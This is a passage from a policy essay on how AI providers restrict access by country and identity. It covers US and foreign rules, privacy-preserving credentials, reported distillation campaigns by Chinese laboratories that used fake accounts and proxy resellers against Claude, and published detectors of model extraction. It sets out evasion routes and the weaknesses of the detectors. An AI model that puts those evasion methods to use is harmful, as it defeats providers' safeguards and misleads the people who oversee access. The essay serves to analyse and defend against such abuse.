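OpenAI's acceptance of residence permits is a partial exception. It allows someone from Minsk or Shanghai to qualify, which a rule based on nationality would not, but only after moving to a supported country.

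Technology is not the main obstacle to extending identity checks. Anthropic already accepts IDs from most countries, and OpenAI could drop its requirement that the document come from a supported country. Businesses would be harder to verify. To check a hospital in Sudan or a software company in Shenzhen, a provider needs records it can consult and has reason to trust. Chinese data companies cut foreign clients off from some corporate records in 2022 and 2023, so a provider might be able to verify a Chinese engineer's passport in a minute but have no good way to find out who owns her employer.

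### Egan and Heim's alternative to a blanket ban

The 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim remains the most detailed case for replacing a broad ban with customer checks. It covered the computing power used to train AI models, but not the running of finished models. A bill before Congress that year would have stopped anyone in China from using restricted American chips over the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected American cloud companies to lose customers while China invested in its own alternatives.

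Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud company would add up the arithmetic operations each customer ran on its chips. It already has the figures it needs because it bills by the hour. Before a customer reached a set total, the company would check its directors, senior managers and owners and ask what it was building. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the total at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million.

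This is what they meant by more targeted export controls. The government could forbid cloud companies from selling that much computing power to firms on the Entity List without a licence, and leave other Chinese customers alone unless a specific danger emerged. A customer's country would still matter, because the cloud company could report a customer to the government for having an owner based in a "country of concern", a director with a post at one of its research institutes, or a connection from an internet address there. But, much as under the banking standard, none of these would automatically lead to refusal.

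The argument applies only partly to AI models. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that a threshold exempts nearly everyone, but a model needs very little to produce a single dangerous answer. A volume threshold could help against distillation, but it would miss someone who asked for one working exploit. Egan and Heim saw the same limit in their own scheme, since some specialised models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need little computing power to train.

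Cost is also a bigger problem for models. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because only a few very wealthy customers would cross the threshold. An AI company with millions of users would be more like a bank, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. OpenAI has found a reasonable way to limit this cost by tying its strictest checks to the capability a customer wants. It doesn't have to run the checks for GPT-6 Cyber on someone who only uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

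### The US cloud rule that never took effect

The US government came close to adopting a similar check. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the plan to January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Hackers linked to Russia had used American cloud services in the SolarWinds attack on US government networks. The plan stalled when industry objected. The Biden administration revived it, partly because Chinese firms could rent the advanced chips they were no longer allowed to buy.

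The U.S. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email, phone number and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. The companies would have had to verify all this before opening an account and keep the records for at least two years after it closed. Foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

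The proposal exempted US persons, but to apply that exemption, a company would have had to ask everyone whether they qualified and make reasonable efforts to check those who said they did. The definition of a US person included anyone located in the United States. A French engineer on a work visa in Chicago would therefore have been exempt from the cloud rule, yet the same department's order of June 2026 barred her from Claude Fable 5.

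Although officials wanted better information about individual customers, the proposal kept the older option of a country ban. Commerce could have used "special measures" to make a cloud company close or refuse accounts for particular foreigners or whole jurisdictions.

Allison and Triolo pointed out that cloud companies would have to rely on customers for much of the information about the customers' models, and that it was unclear whether this information would be enough to judge the danger. A group of French AI experts also warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report instead to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another.

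They expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but it never arrived. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025. Trump himself had issued the 2021 order on customer identity, so that part of the rule could still come back. In May 2026 the AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as proposed. The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips has since made data centres investigate some of their customers, which achieves one of the proposed rule's aims.

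Even if Commerce had adopted the 2024 proposal, the rule would probably not have covered Claude or ChatGPT. The proposal applied to services that give customers computing resources to run software of their choice. Someone who sends a question to a hosted model is using software that the provider chose.

### Bills in Congress

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security license remote access to controlled items and punish violations. It does not require identity checks, but if the Commerce Department used it to require licences for certain users, a company would have to find out which of its customers needed one. The bill would affect a hosted model only if the department first brought that model under export control.

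The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and has made little visible progress since. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging support for it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In July, sources expected the Senate's annual defence bill to include three bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

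Other bills from 2026 approach the problem differently:

- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. The reports would be voluntary, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, would set national rules for the largest AI developers. The summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) includes independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, but no customer identity checks.
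- An October bill would have the government write guidance on stopping distillation, as Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported. Guidance might recommend identity checks, but companies could ignore it.

For now, AI companies decide for themselves how carefully to check. The history of banking gives little reason to expect that voluntary effort, or even a law that nobody enforces, will be enough. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely neglected their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep criminals and rival laboratories away from their models, but also to make signing up easy.

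### The EU, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves them considerable choice about how. Its accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. A company can therefore use identity checks to help show that it takes its duties seriously, or it can choose another method.

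Britain has no equivalent law for AI models. Its closest large-scale experience is with the Online Safety Act, which since July 2025 has required pornography sites to check that their users are adults. Sanctions law also bars British and EU companies from certain dealings with people on their own governments' sanctions lists. This gives companies a reason to screen customers' names, but it doesn't require them to verify everyone who uses a model.

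China went much further in January 2023, when it began requiring providers of "deep synthesis" services, which cover AI-generated text, images, sound and video, to verify users' real identities. Providers can use a phone number, a national ID number, a company's registration code or a state identity service. A phone number is usually enough, because people in China have to show identification to buy a SIM card.

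The Chinese rule serves a different purpose from Daybreak. It helps the authorities trace what people publish, and doesn't require a provider to give a hospital's security team a more capable model than a teenager gets. Nearly every adult in China can pass the check. The rule shows that a country can verify users on a huge scale, at least where the state already links phone numbers to names, but it offers little guidance on how to decide which users to trust.

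### Proving one fact without showing a passport

A provider often needs much less information than a passport contains. It might need to know only that a user lives in Poland, to apply a country rule, or that the user is not on a blocklist. Privacy-preserving credentials let someone prove one such fact without revealing the rest of their information.

The simpler version lets the Warsaw founder prove one fact about herself without revealing the others. A government takes each fact, such as her name, birth date or country of residence, combines it with a random number and uses a mathematical function to turn the two into a scrambled code. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the fact from the code. The government then signs the codes and sends the facts, random numbers and signed codes to her phone. When a provider asks where she lives, the phone reveals only the word "Poland" and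 its random number. The provider puts them through the same function, and if the result matches one of the signed codes, it knows that the government vouched for her answer.

But if she shows the same signed codes to two companies, the companies can compare the codes and work out that they have the same customer. The government can recognise the codes too. It can reduce the problem by issuing her a large batch of single-use credentials. A zero-knowledge proof protects her better. Her phone produces a fresh mathematical proof that she holds a valid government signature on a statement that she lives in Poland, without revealing the signature. Two such proofs have nothing in common that would link them to her.

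The same method can show that someone is not on a list. In a list of banned passport numbers in ascending order, 4,100 might be followed directly by 4,900. If the founder's number is 4,527, her phone can prove that a government signed her passport number and that the number falls between two neighbouring entries, so it is not on the list. The provider learns neither her number nor which two entries it falls between.

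Sanctions lists identify people by names, aliases and approximate birth dates, often with several spellings of an Arabic or Russian name, and many entries have no passport number, so a human reviewer may have to decide whether two records describe the same person. It would be more practical for a bank to do the ordinary screening and issue a credential marked "no match on this date". The provider would have to trust the bank's work, and the credential would need to expire quickly because governments can add names on any day.

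Anonymity also makes it harder to enforce a ban. If OpenAI doesn't know who the founder is, she could open a new account after losing the old one. A credential can prevent this by generating a code that is always the same for her at OpenAI but different at every other company. OpenAI could block the code without learning her name. But it could not tell the police who she was unless the issuer kept a way to identify her, which would make the system less private.

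Some of this technology is already in use. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its digital wallet in 2025, and a 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets must let people share selected facts instead of a whole document. China introduced an online identity in July 2025 that can hide a user's name from a website, but the police ministry runs the system and can identify every user.

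Proofs of age are therefore fairly mature, and proofs of residence or nationality could follow once enough people have wallets. A credential for sanctions screening is much further off, because no bank or government issues one widely and nobody has settled who would be liable for a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI also currently reject digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, so the Warsaw founder still has to photograph a physical ID card.

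## How users get round country bans and identity checks

People can get round a country ban by hiding their location, and round an identity check by using a false or borrowed identity. Governments and arms traders evaded UN sanctions in similar ways, using front companies, borrowed names and trade through third countries. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accused outsiders of harvesting their models' answers on a large scale. Anthropic published enough figures to estimate what evasion would cost if every account needed a verified identity, and a well-funded laboratory could probably afford it.

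### Smuggled oil and renamed ships

Iraq got round its embargo mainly by selling oil to its neighbours. An inquiry into the Oil-for-Food programme, led by the former US central bank chairman Paul Volcker, estimated in 2005 that Iraq had earned about $11 billion from oil smuggled outside the programme, much of it through trade deals with Jordan, Turkey and Syria. Iraq earned roughly another $1.8 billion by demanding secret payments from companies that traded within the programme. The Australian wheat exporter AWB, for example, appeared to be paying a Jordanian business when it paid more than $220 million in trucking fees to Alia, which did none of the trucking and partly belonged to Iraq's transport ministry.

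Council members knew that trucks were carrying oil into Jordan and Turkey, and largely tolerated the trade because the embargo had hurt both countries' economies.

North Korea's networks had to get round lists of names as well as trade bans. In July 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship carrying Cuban fighter jets and missile parts under sacks of sugar. The Security Council listed the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management, a year later. A UN panel of experts reported that by early 2015 thirteen of the company's fourteen ships had new registered owners or managers. A port official who searched those ships' records for the listed name would no longer have found it.

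In 2017 the panel identified Glocom, a supplier of military radios with a Malaysian address, as a front for a North Korean company linked to that country's main intelligence agency. The UN had listed the agency but not Glocom. Such networks may also use nominees, who hold shares or a directorship on paper for somebody else, so that a customer who looks up the company finds an ordinary local name.

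Iraq needed neighbours willing to break the embargo, whereas Ocean Maritime Management could evade sanctions with little more than new paperwork. A blocklist does little to stop someone who comes back under a new name. An allowlist is harder to get round because each new name must come with evidence, but someone with a genuine passport can supply that evidence for another person.

### The campaigns against Claude

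On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to improve their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude, and MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges.

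A typical prompt looked harmless. One asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and its campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours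 of the model's release.

The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, as Khilar notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026).

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators on 10 June. It said that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026)). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the letter named Alibaba's Qwen laboratory and alleged the use of some 25,000 fake accounts. By September the company had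 accused seven Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
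| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The periods differ, so the table is a poor guide to which company did the most per day. Some of the growth since February may come from better detection.

### Proxy resellers

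The laboratories generally reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models where the developers do not offer it. According to Anthropic, these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and use API credentials stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

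Anthropic reports that MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own or any other Chinese models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the customers' conversations for training. Glocom used the same arrangement, and a provider would need to find the shell company's real owner to detect it.

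SenseTime bought some of its material from data vendors, which had obtained it from services that gave people access to Claude and logged their conversations. A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so neither a country ban nor an identity check can stop it directly.

In other cases the person using Claude didn't know it. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. One of Moonshot's users was probably affiliated with the Chinese army and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek relayed requests to Claude from someone handling data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic's country ban was meant to exclude users like these, but they reached Claude without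 trying to get round it. A passport check would have identified only the people who opened the accounts.

### How strong the accusations are

Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they reported on it. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry.

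On 8 September the US National Security Agency and two other agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, of industrial-scale distillation. The next day China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry said that American developers distil models too. Chen and Li also complain that the US agencies published no evidence.

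Some of the scepticism came from outside China. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described commentators who found it ironic that Anthropic was complaining about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers told the South China Morning Post in July that there was no evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model.

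There is little reason to doubt that someone ran large networks of false accounts, because several American companies have described similar activity and Anthropic has given specific counts. Anthropic's claims about who ran each network are less certain. They are detailed and plausible, but outsiders cannot check them without the company's logs. It is least certain how much the campaigns improved the Chinese models. Pointing out that everyone distils is a fair reply to the charge of copying, but not to the charge of using false identities and stolen cards.

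### What evasion costs

The February campaigns made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. If every account had required a verified identity, and resellers had paid a willing person in a supported country $50 to borrow each identity, the campaigns would have cost an extra $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents an exchange. The $50 is an assumption, not a market price.

The extra cost per exchange is the price of an identity divided by the number of exchanges it provides before the provider cuts it off. A provider can therefore raise the cost by making identities harder to borrow, or by using usage limits and faster bans to reduce the number of exchanges each one provides. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. At that rate, an account would complete about 71 exchanges in two hours.

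| Exchanges per identity | Identities needed for 16 million exchanges | Total cost | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 670, as in the February campaigns | 24,000 | $1.2 million | 7.5 cents |
| 100, with a fixed limit | 160,000 | $8 million | 50 cents |
| About 71, with a ban after two hours | About 225,000 | $11.3 million | 70 cents |
| 20, with a limit of 10 an hour and a ban after two hours | 800,000 | $40 million | $2.50 |

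A provider could limit only new or suspicious accounts to 10 exchanges an hour, because an honest programmer's coding agent can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon. The price of an identity would probably rise above $50, because a reseller would have to recruit 800,000 different people under a one-account-per-person rule like OpenAI's.

Even so, a large laboratory could afford most of these costs. The $1.2 million is small compared with the estimated $50 million of computing used to build GPT-4. A laboratory can also use the answers to train a model that it sells to millions of people, so each answer is worth more to it than to someone who uses it once.

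A small fraud business has much thinner margins. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to impersonate people on dating apps. The studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks to at least 25,000 people. An extra 7.5 cents per message would have cost it $177,000, or about $7 per person. An extra 70 cents per message would have cost about $66 per person, which is probably more than many of those people would ever have spent.

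The price does less to stop a criminal who needs only one dangerous answer, because he can pay $50 once. But if the provider banned each account at the first dangerous request, and one attempt in twenty succeeded, he would spend $1,000 on average per success. A state laboratory could easily afford that. The criminal could also buy a little time on a reseller's verified account, as the dating studio did with unverified ones, and the reseller would spread the cost of the identity over all its customers. Identity checks therefore raise the price for small criminals only if the provider also finds and closes resold accounts.

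A provider can also make each exchange less useful to a distiller. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) reports a test by Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Anthropic now shows users only summaries and has made the original reasoning harder to recover. It sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to recover it, and since 24 September has charged them for requests that its safeguards block.

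These measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the fall is in reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that make up Claude's reasoning. If the whole reduction came from getting less out of each exchange, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many exchanges for the same data. At the February rate of use, the borrowed identities would then cost between $12 million and $120 million. But Anthropic's figures cover only the extraction it detects.

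*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to make extra accounts less useful to distillers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so fifty accounts that ask similar questions normally get fifty different answers, all useful for training. The proposed method links the random choices across accounts. Each customer still gets an answer as good as before, but the fifty answers have more in common, so a distiller learns less from collecting them. The method should help less if every account asks about something different.

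Good defences at one company may just send distillers to another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, where they judged the safeguards weaker.

### What behaviour reveals without a passport

A provider can look for distillation without knowing who anyone is. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a simple way of doing so. Their software converts each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then takes a batch of 1,500 incoming questions and compares it with batches that ordinary users sent in the past. The score, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

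average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches.

If both batches contain the same mixture of recipes, homework and code, questions are about as similar between batches as within them, and the score is close to zero. If the new batch contains a thousand variations on one kind of medical question, its questions resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones, and the score rises. The software raises an alarm when the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparing ordinary batches with each other, so it needs no examples of past attacks.

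Liu and colleagues report that the software raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack questions, 93.7% of those in which attackers supplied a tenth of the questions, and 59% of those in which they supplied a twentieth. The software needs a lot of traffic. In a separate test on part of the data, with attackers supplying a twentieth of the questions, detection fell from 74.4% with batches of 1,500 to 1.2% with batches of 100. The reference traffic also has to be free of attack questions. When attackers had supplied a twentieth of it, the software raised false alarms on 62.7% of ordinary batches.

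The false-alarm rate was higher on real conversations. Khilar ran a version of the same test on about a million questions put to a public chatbot, and it raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, against a target of 1%. Real users often act alike without conspiring. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework the night before it is due, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A detector can pick out a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of honest users that week.

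Khilar's own detector did better. It caught campaigns that drew their questions from standard datasets in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. But the campaign's 50 accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas they would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable. Khilar calls this kind of monitoring "a filter, not a wall", which seems right. Evading it does at least make a campaign less effective, since those that escaped every detector improved the copying model at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did.

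This kind of detector also cannot show why people are asking. In Khilar's tests, honest groups ran a standard set of maths problems through three or ten accounts. An earlier version of the detector flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged distillers. A company comparing AI models before buying one would look much the same.

Detection works much better once the provider has identified some of the accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied the timing of requests. A distiller with thousands of accounts needs software to share the work among them, and that software often leaves a timing pattern in the provider's logs. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could rank most of the others well above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, for several common types of software. But an honest company that spreads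 its work over several accounts can produce the same pattern.

Anthropic has not published how its detectors work. Khilar reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, "often in less than two hours" after they joined a campaign, and that it puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. If those figures are right, its detectors work considerably better than the published methods, perhaps because Anthropic can combine behaviour with payment details, internet addresses and knowledge of earlier campaigns.

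### What a verified identity adds

A verified identity lets the provider link accounts more reliably. Two accounts opened with the same passport almost certainly belong to the same person, whereas a similar pattern of activity only suggests that they may belong to the same campaign. The provider can also use the identity to recognise a banned user who tries to return. If the banned account was tied only to an email address, the user can sign up again with a new free address, but a user whose identity was verified has to find another person willing to lend a passport and complete the face check.

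Knowing who a customer is can also help a provider explain a suspicious pattern. If a firm in Lyon sends ten thousand maths problems through ten accounts, a provider that knows the firm can ask why and check its explanation. Otherwise, the provider has to choose between banning what may be a legitimate customer and tolerating what may be a distiller. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology, where the same answer can help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon. It expects to need information about accounts and institutions as well as content filters.

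Identity checks also make it possible to punish someone, though often the wrong person. A student in Ohio who sells a verified account for $50 could lose access permanently and, in a serious case, might face legal trouble, but the engineers in Beijing who use the account are much harder to punish. UN sanctions have the same weakness when a local director takes the blame for a foreign owner. The threat of punishment may still make borrowed identities scarcer and more expensive if people know about it before they sell.

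Anthropic already combines the two approaches. Signs of abuse such as resale can trigger its identity check, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February it also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. A reseller can still run a lot of work through an account before anything triggers a check.

### Open-weight models

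A user who cannot get into Claude can download an open-weight model instead. The best ones now come from Chinese companies. According to Chen and Li, Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and not all the Chinese models on it are open-weight, but developers regard Chinese models as serious alternatives.

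Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Just Security. If that gap holds, an open-weight model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, should appear around January 2027. The gap may be larger for some skills, and a laboratory may keep its best model closed.

A downloadable model seven months behind the best is probably good enough for the hospital programmer who wants to check her drug-dosing software, if the hospital owns or can rent the hardware to run it. It is also good enough for much of what the military laboratory across town wants to do. The delay matters more for finding flaws in software. If hospitals and power companies get a new model first, they have several months to fix the flaws they find with it before attackers can download something similar. A restriction could therefore be useful even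 if it holds for only seven months.

Distillation may shorten the delay. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way. If Anthropic is right, some of what a false account collects may end up in a model that anyone can download. According to Shen, researchers who dispute the accusations against Moonshot point instead to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Both explanations could be partly true. Chinese laboratories have able engineers who would keep improving their models without Claude, though perhaps more slowly.

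A government that wanted to close this route would have to restrict open-weight models, including at home, where companies have built products on them. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 US start-ups have asked the federal government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, because they fear that doing so would make American companies less competitive.

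## What each approach costs people who are not its target

Losing access to an AI model is a much smaller harm than losing food or medicine. The embargo on Iraq crippled a national economy, whereas someone whom Anthropic refuses can still buy food, see a doctor and, in most places, use a rival's model or an open-weight one. But country bans and identity checks still burden harmless people, usually most of all those with little money or few documents.

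### What people lose without a model

Some of the best evidence on medical use comes from Kenya. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave some clinicians an AI assistant that commented on their notes during visits. In a study of almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report a significantly better recovery, so the effect on their health may have been small. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers found that secondary pupils who used Microsoft's Copilot in a six-week after-school programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not attend. Teachers guided the sessions, so the gain can't be attributed to the software alone.

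A clinic in Damascus or a school in Havana could not openly copy either project with OpenAI's models. It could try an open-weight model, since the best are now much more capable than the models used in both trials, but it would need the hardware and someone to set up the system.

The loss is harder to make up in cybersecurity, where a few months' delay matters. When an American company uses a new model to find a flaw in widely used software, a hospital in an excluded country eventually gets the repair too, but nobody abroad will check the hospital's own billing system for flaws.

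Researchers in Iran lose several tools at once. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) describes repeated tests on ordinary home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Google's Gemini displayed a message that the country was not supported. Google's research assistant NotebookLM refused access, and so did Docker, which programmers use to package software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Without such tools, a student may be unable to rerun another laboratory's analysis. Some students get around the blocks through unverified third-party services, which can expose their data to theft and surveillance. Foreign companies are only part of the problem. Iran had also been under an internet blackout for more than 70 days when Jafarbeklou wrote, and unblocking Gemini would not help students who have no connection.

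Many people in excluded countries use the models anyway. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (*Where there's a will there's a way*, 2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before journal publication. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts, then trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words such as "delve" that early versions of ChatGPT overused. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public.

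More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, so the result is mainly about Chinese scientists, who had good reason to want help with their English. It shows that the ban kept few of them out when OpenAI relied on internet addresses and phone numbers to enforce it. It can't show how much trouble the workarounds caused or how many people gave up.

A professor in Shanghai can pay for a VPN and a foreign phone number more easily than a nurse in Aleppo can. In the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), digital rights specialist Amir Rashidi similarly says that poorer Iranians lack both the money and the technical knowledge to get round blocks, so they use domestic services that the state can monitor. A country ban that can be evaded may therefore exclude the nurse but not a well-funded laboratory.

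### Deaths under economic sanctions

Restrictions on a whole country do far more damage when they cover trade and finance. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025, *The Lancet Global Health*) tracks death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 to see how they changed when a country came under sanctions. It adjusts for worldwide trends and for each country's income, wars, schooling and political system.

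The main difficulty is that governments tend to impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, where deaths might have risen anyway. The researchers used several methods to deal with this:

- They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They checked whether deaths had started to rise before the sanctions, and found no sign of it.
- They used votes in the UN General Assembly as a natural experiment. The United States and the EU are more likely to sanction countries that vote differently from them, and a country's votes should not affect its people's health in any other way.

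Sanctions raised the death rate of children under five by about 9%, and that of people aged 60 to 80 by about 2%. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality rose by about 6% in the first three years and by more than 10% after seven. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated that unilateral sanctions, meaning those the United States or the EU imposed without a UN sanctions regime against the same country, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000).

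Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions in any of their 14 estimates, six of which pointed towards fewer deaths. They suggest that public scrutiny at the UN may make its sanctions less harmful, but warn that their data can't rule out a substantial effect. An earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average.

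Iran is an awkward case for both studies. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, points out that Iran's life expectancy shows no clear break despite some of the world's heaviest sanctions. A separate study of 28 health indicators there found no stable effect on many major causes of death, but did find recurring problems with the price and supply of medicines. Majdzadeh concludes that Iranian households and the health system may have absorbed much of the harm, and that researchers should monitor medicine shortages and interrupted treatment instead of waiting for deaths.

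The estimate of 564,258 deaths also depends on applying an average effect to every sanctioned country. Rodríguez and colleagues say this is 3.6% of all deaths in those countries, which implies a total of almost 16 million deaths a year, more than a quarter of the world's total. That number is hard to reach without China, which has been under US and European arms embargoes since 1989 but traded heavily with both throughout the decade in question. If the calculation includes China, a good part of the estimated toll may come from sanctions that barely affected the economy.

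The study's funder, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, has long criticized US sanctions. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* found that an earlier Venezuela paper that Weisbrot co-wrote used a method unsuitable for estimating the effect of sanctions. The Lancet study has a much stronger design and is good evidence that broad economic sanctions kill people, though the exact number of deaths is much less certain.

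The study doesn't compare country bans with named lists, so it can't show that lists are safer. It also gives no reason to expect that an AI ban would cause deaths. Economic sanctions harm health by reducing public revenue and imports and by making it harder for aid agencies to work, and refusing someone a Claude account has none of these effects.

### Why banks refuse lawful customers

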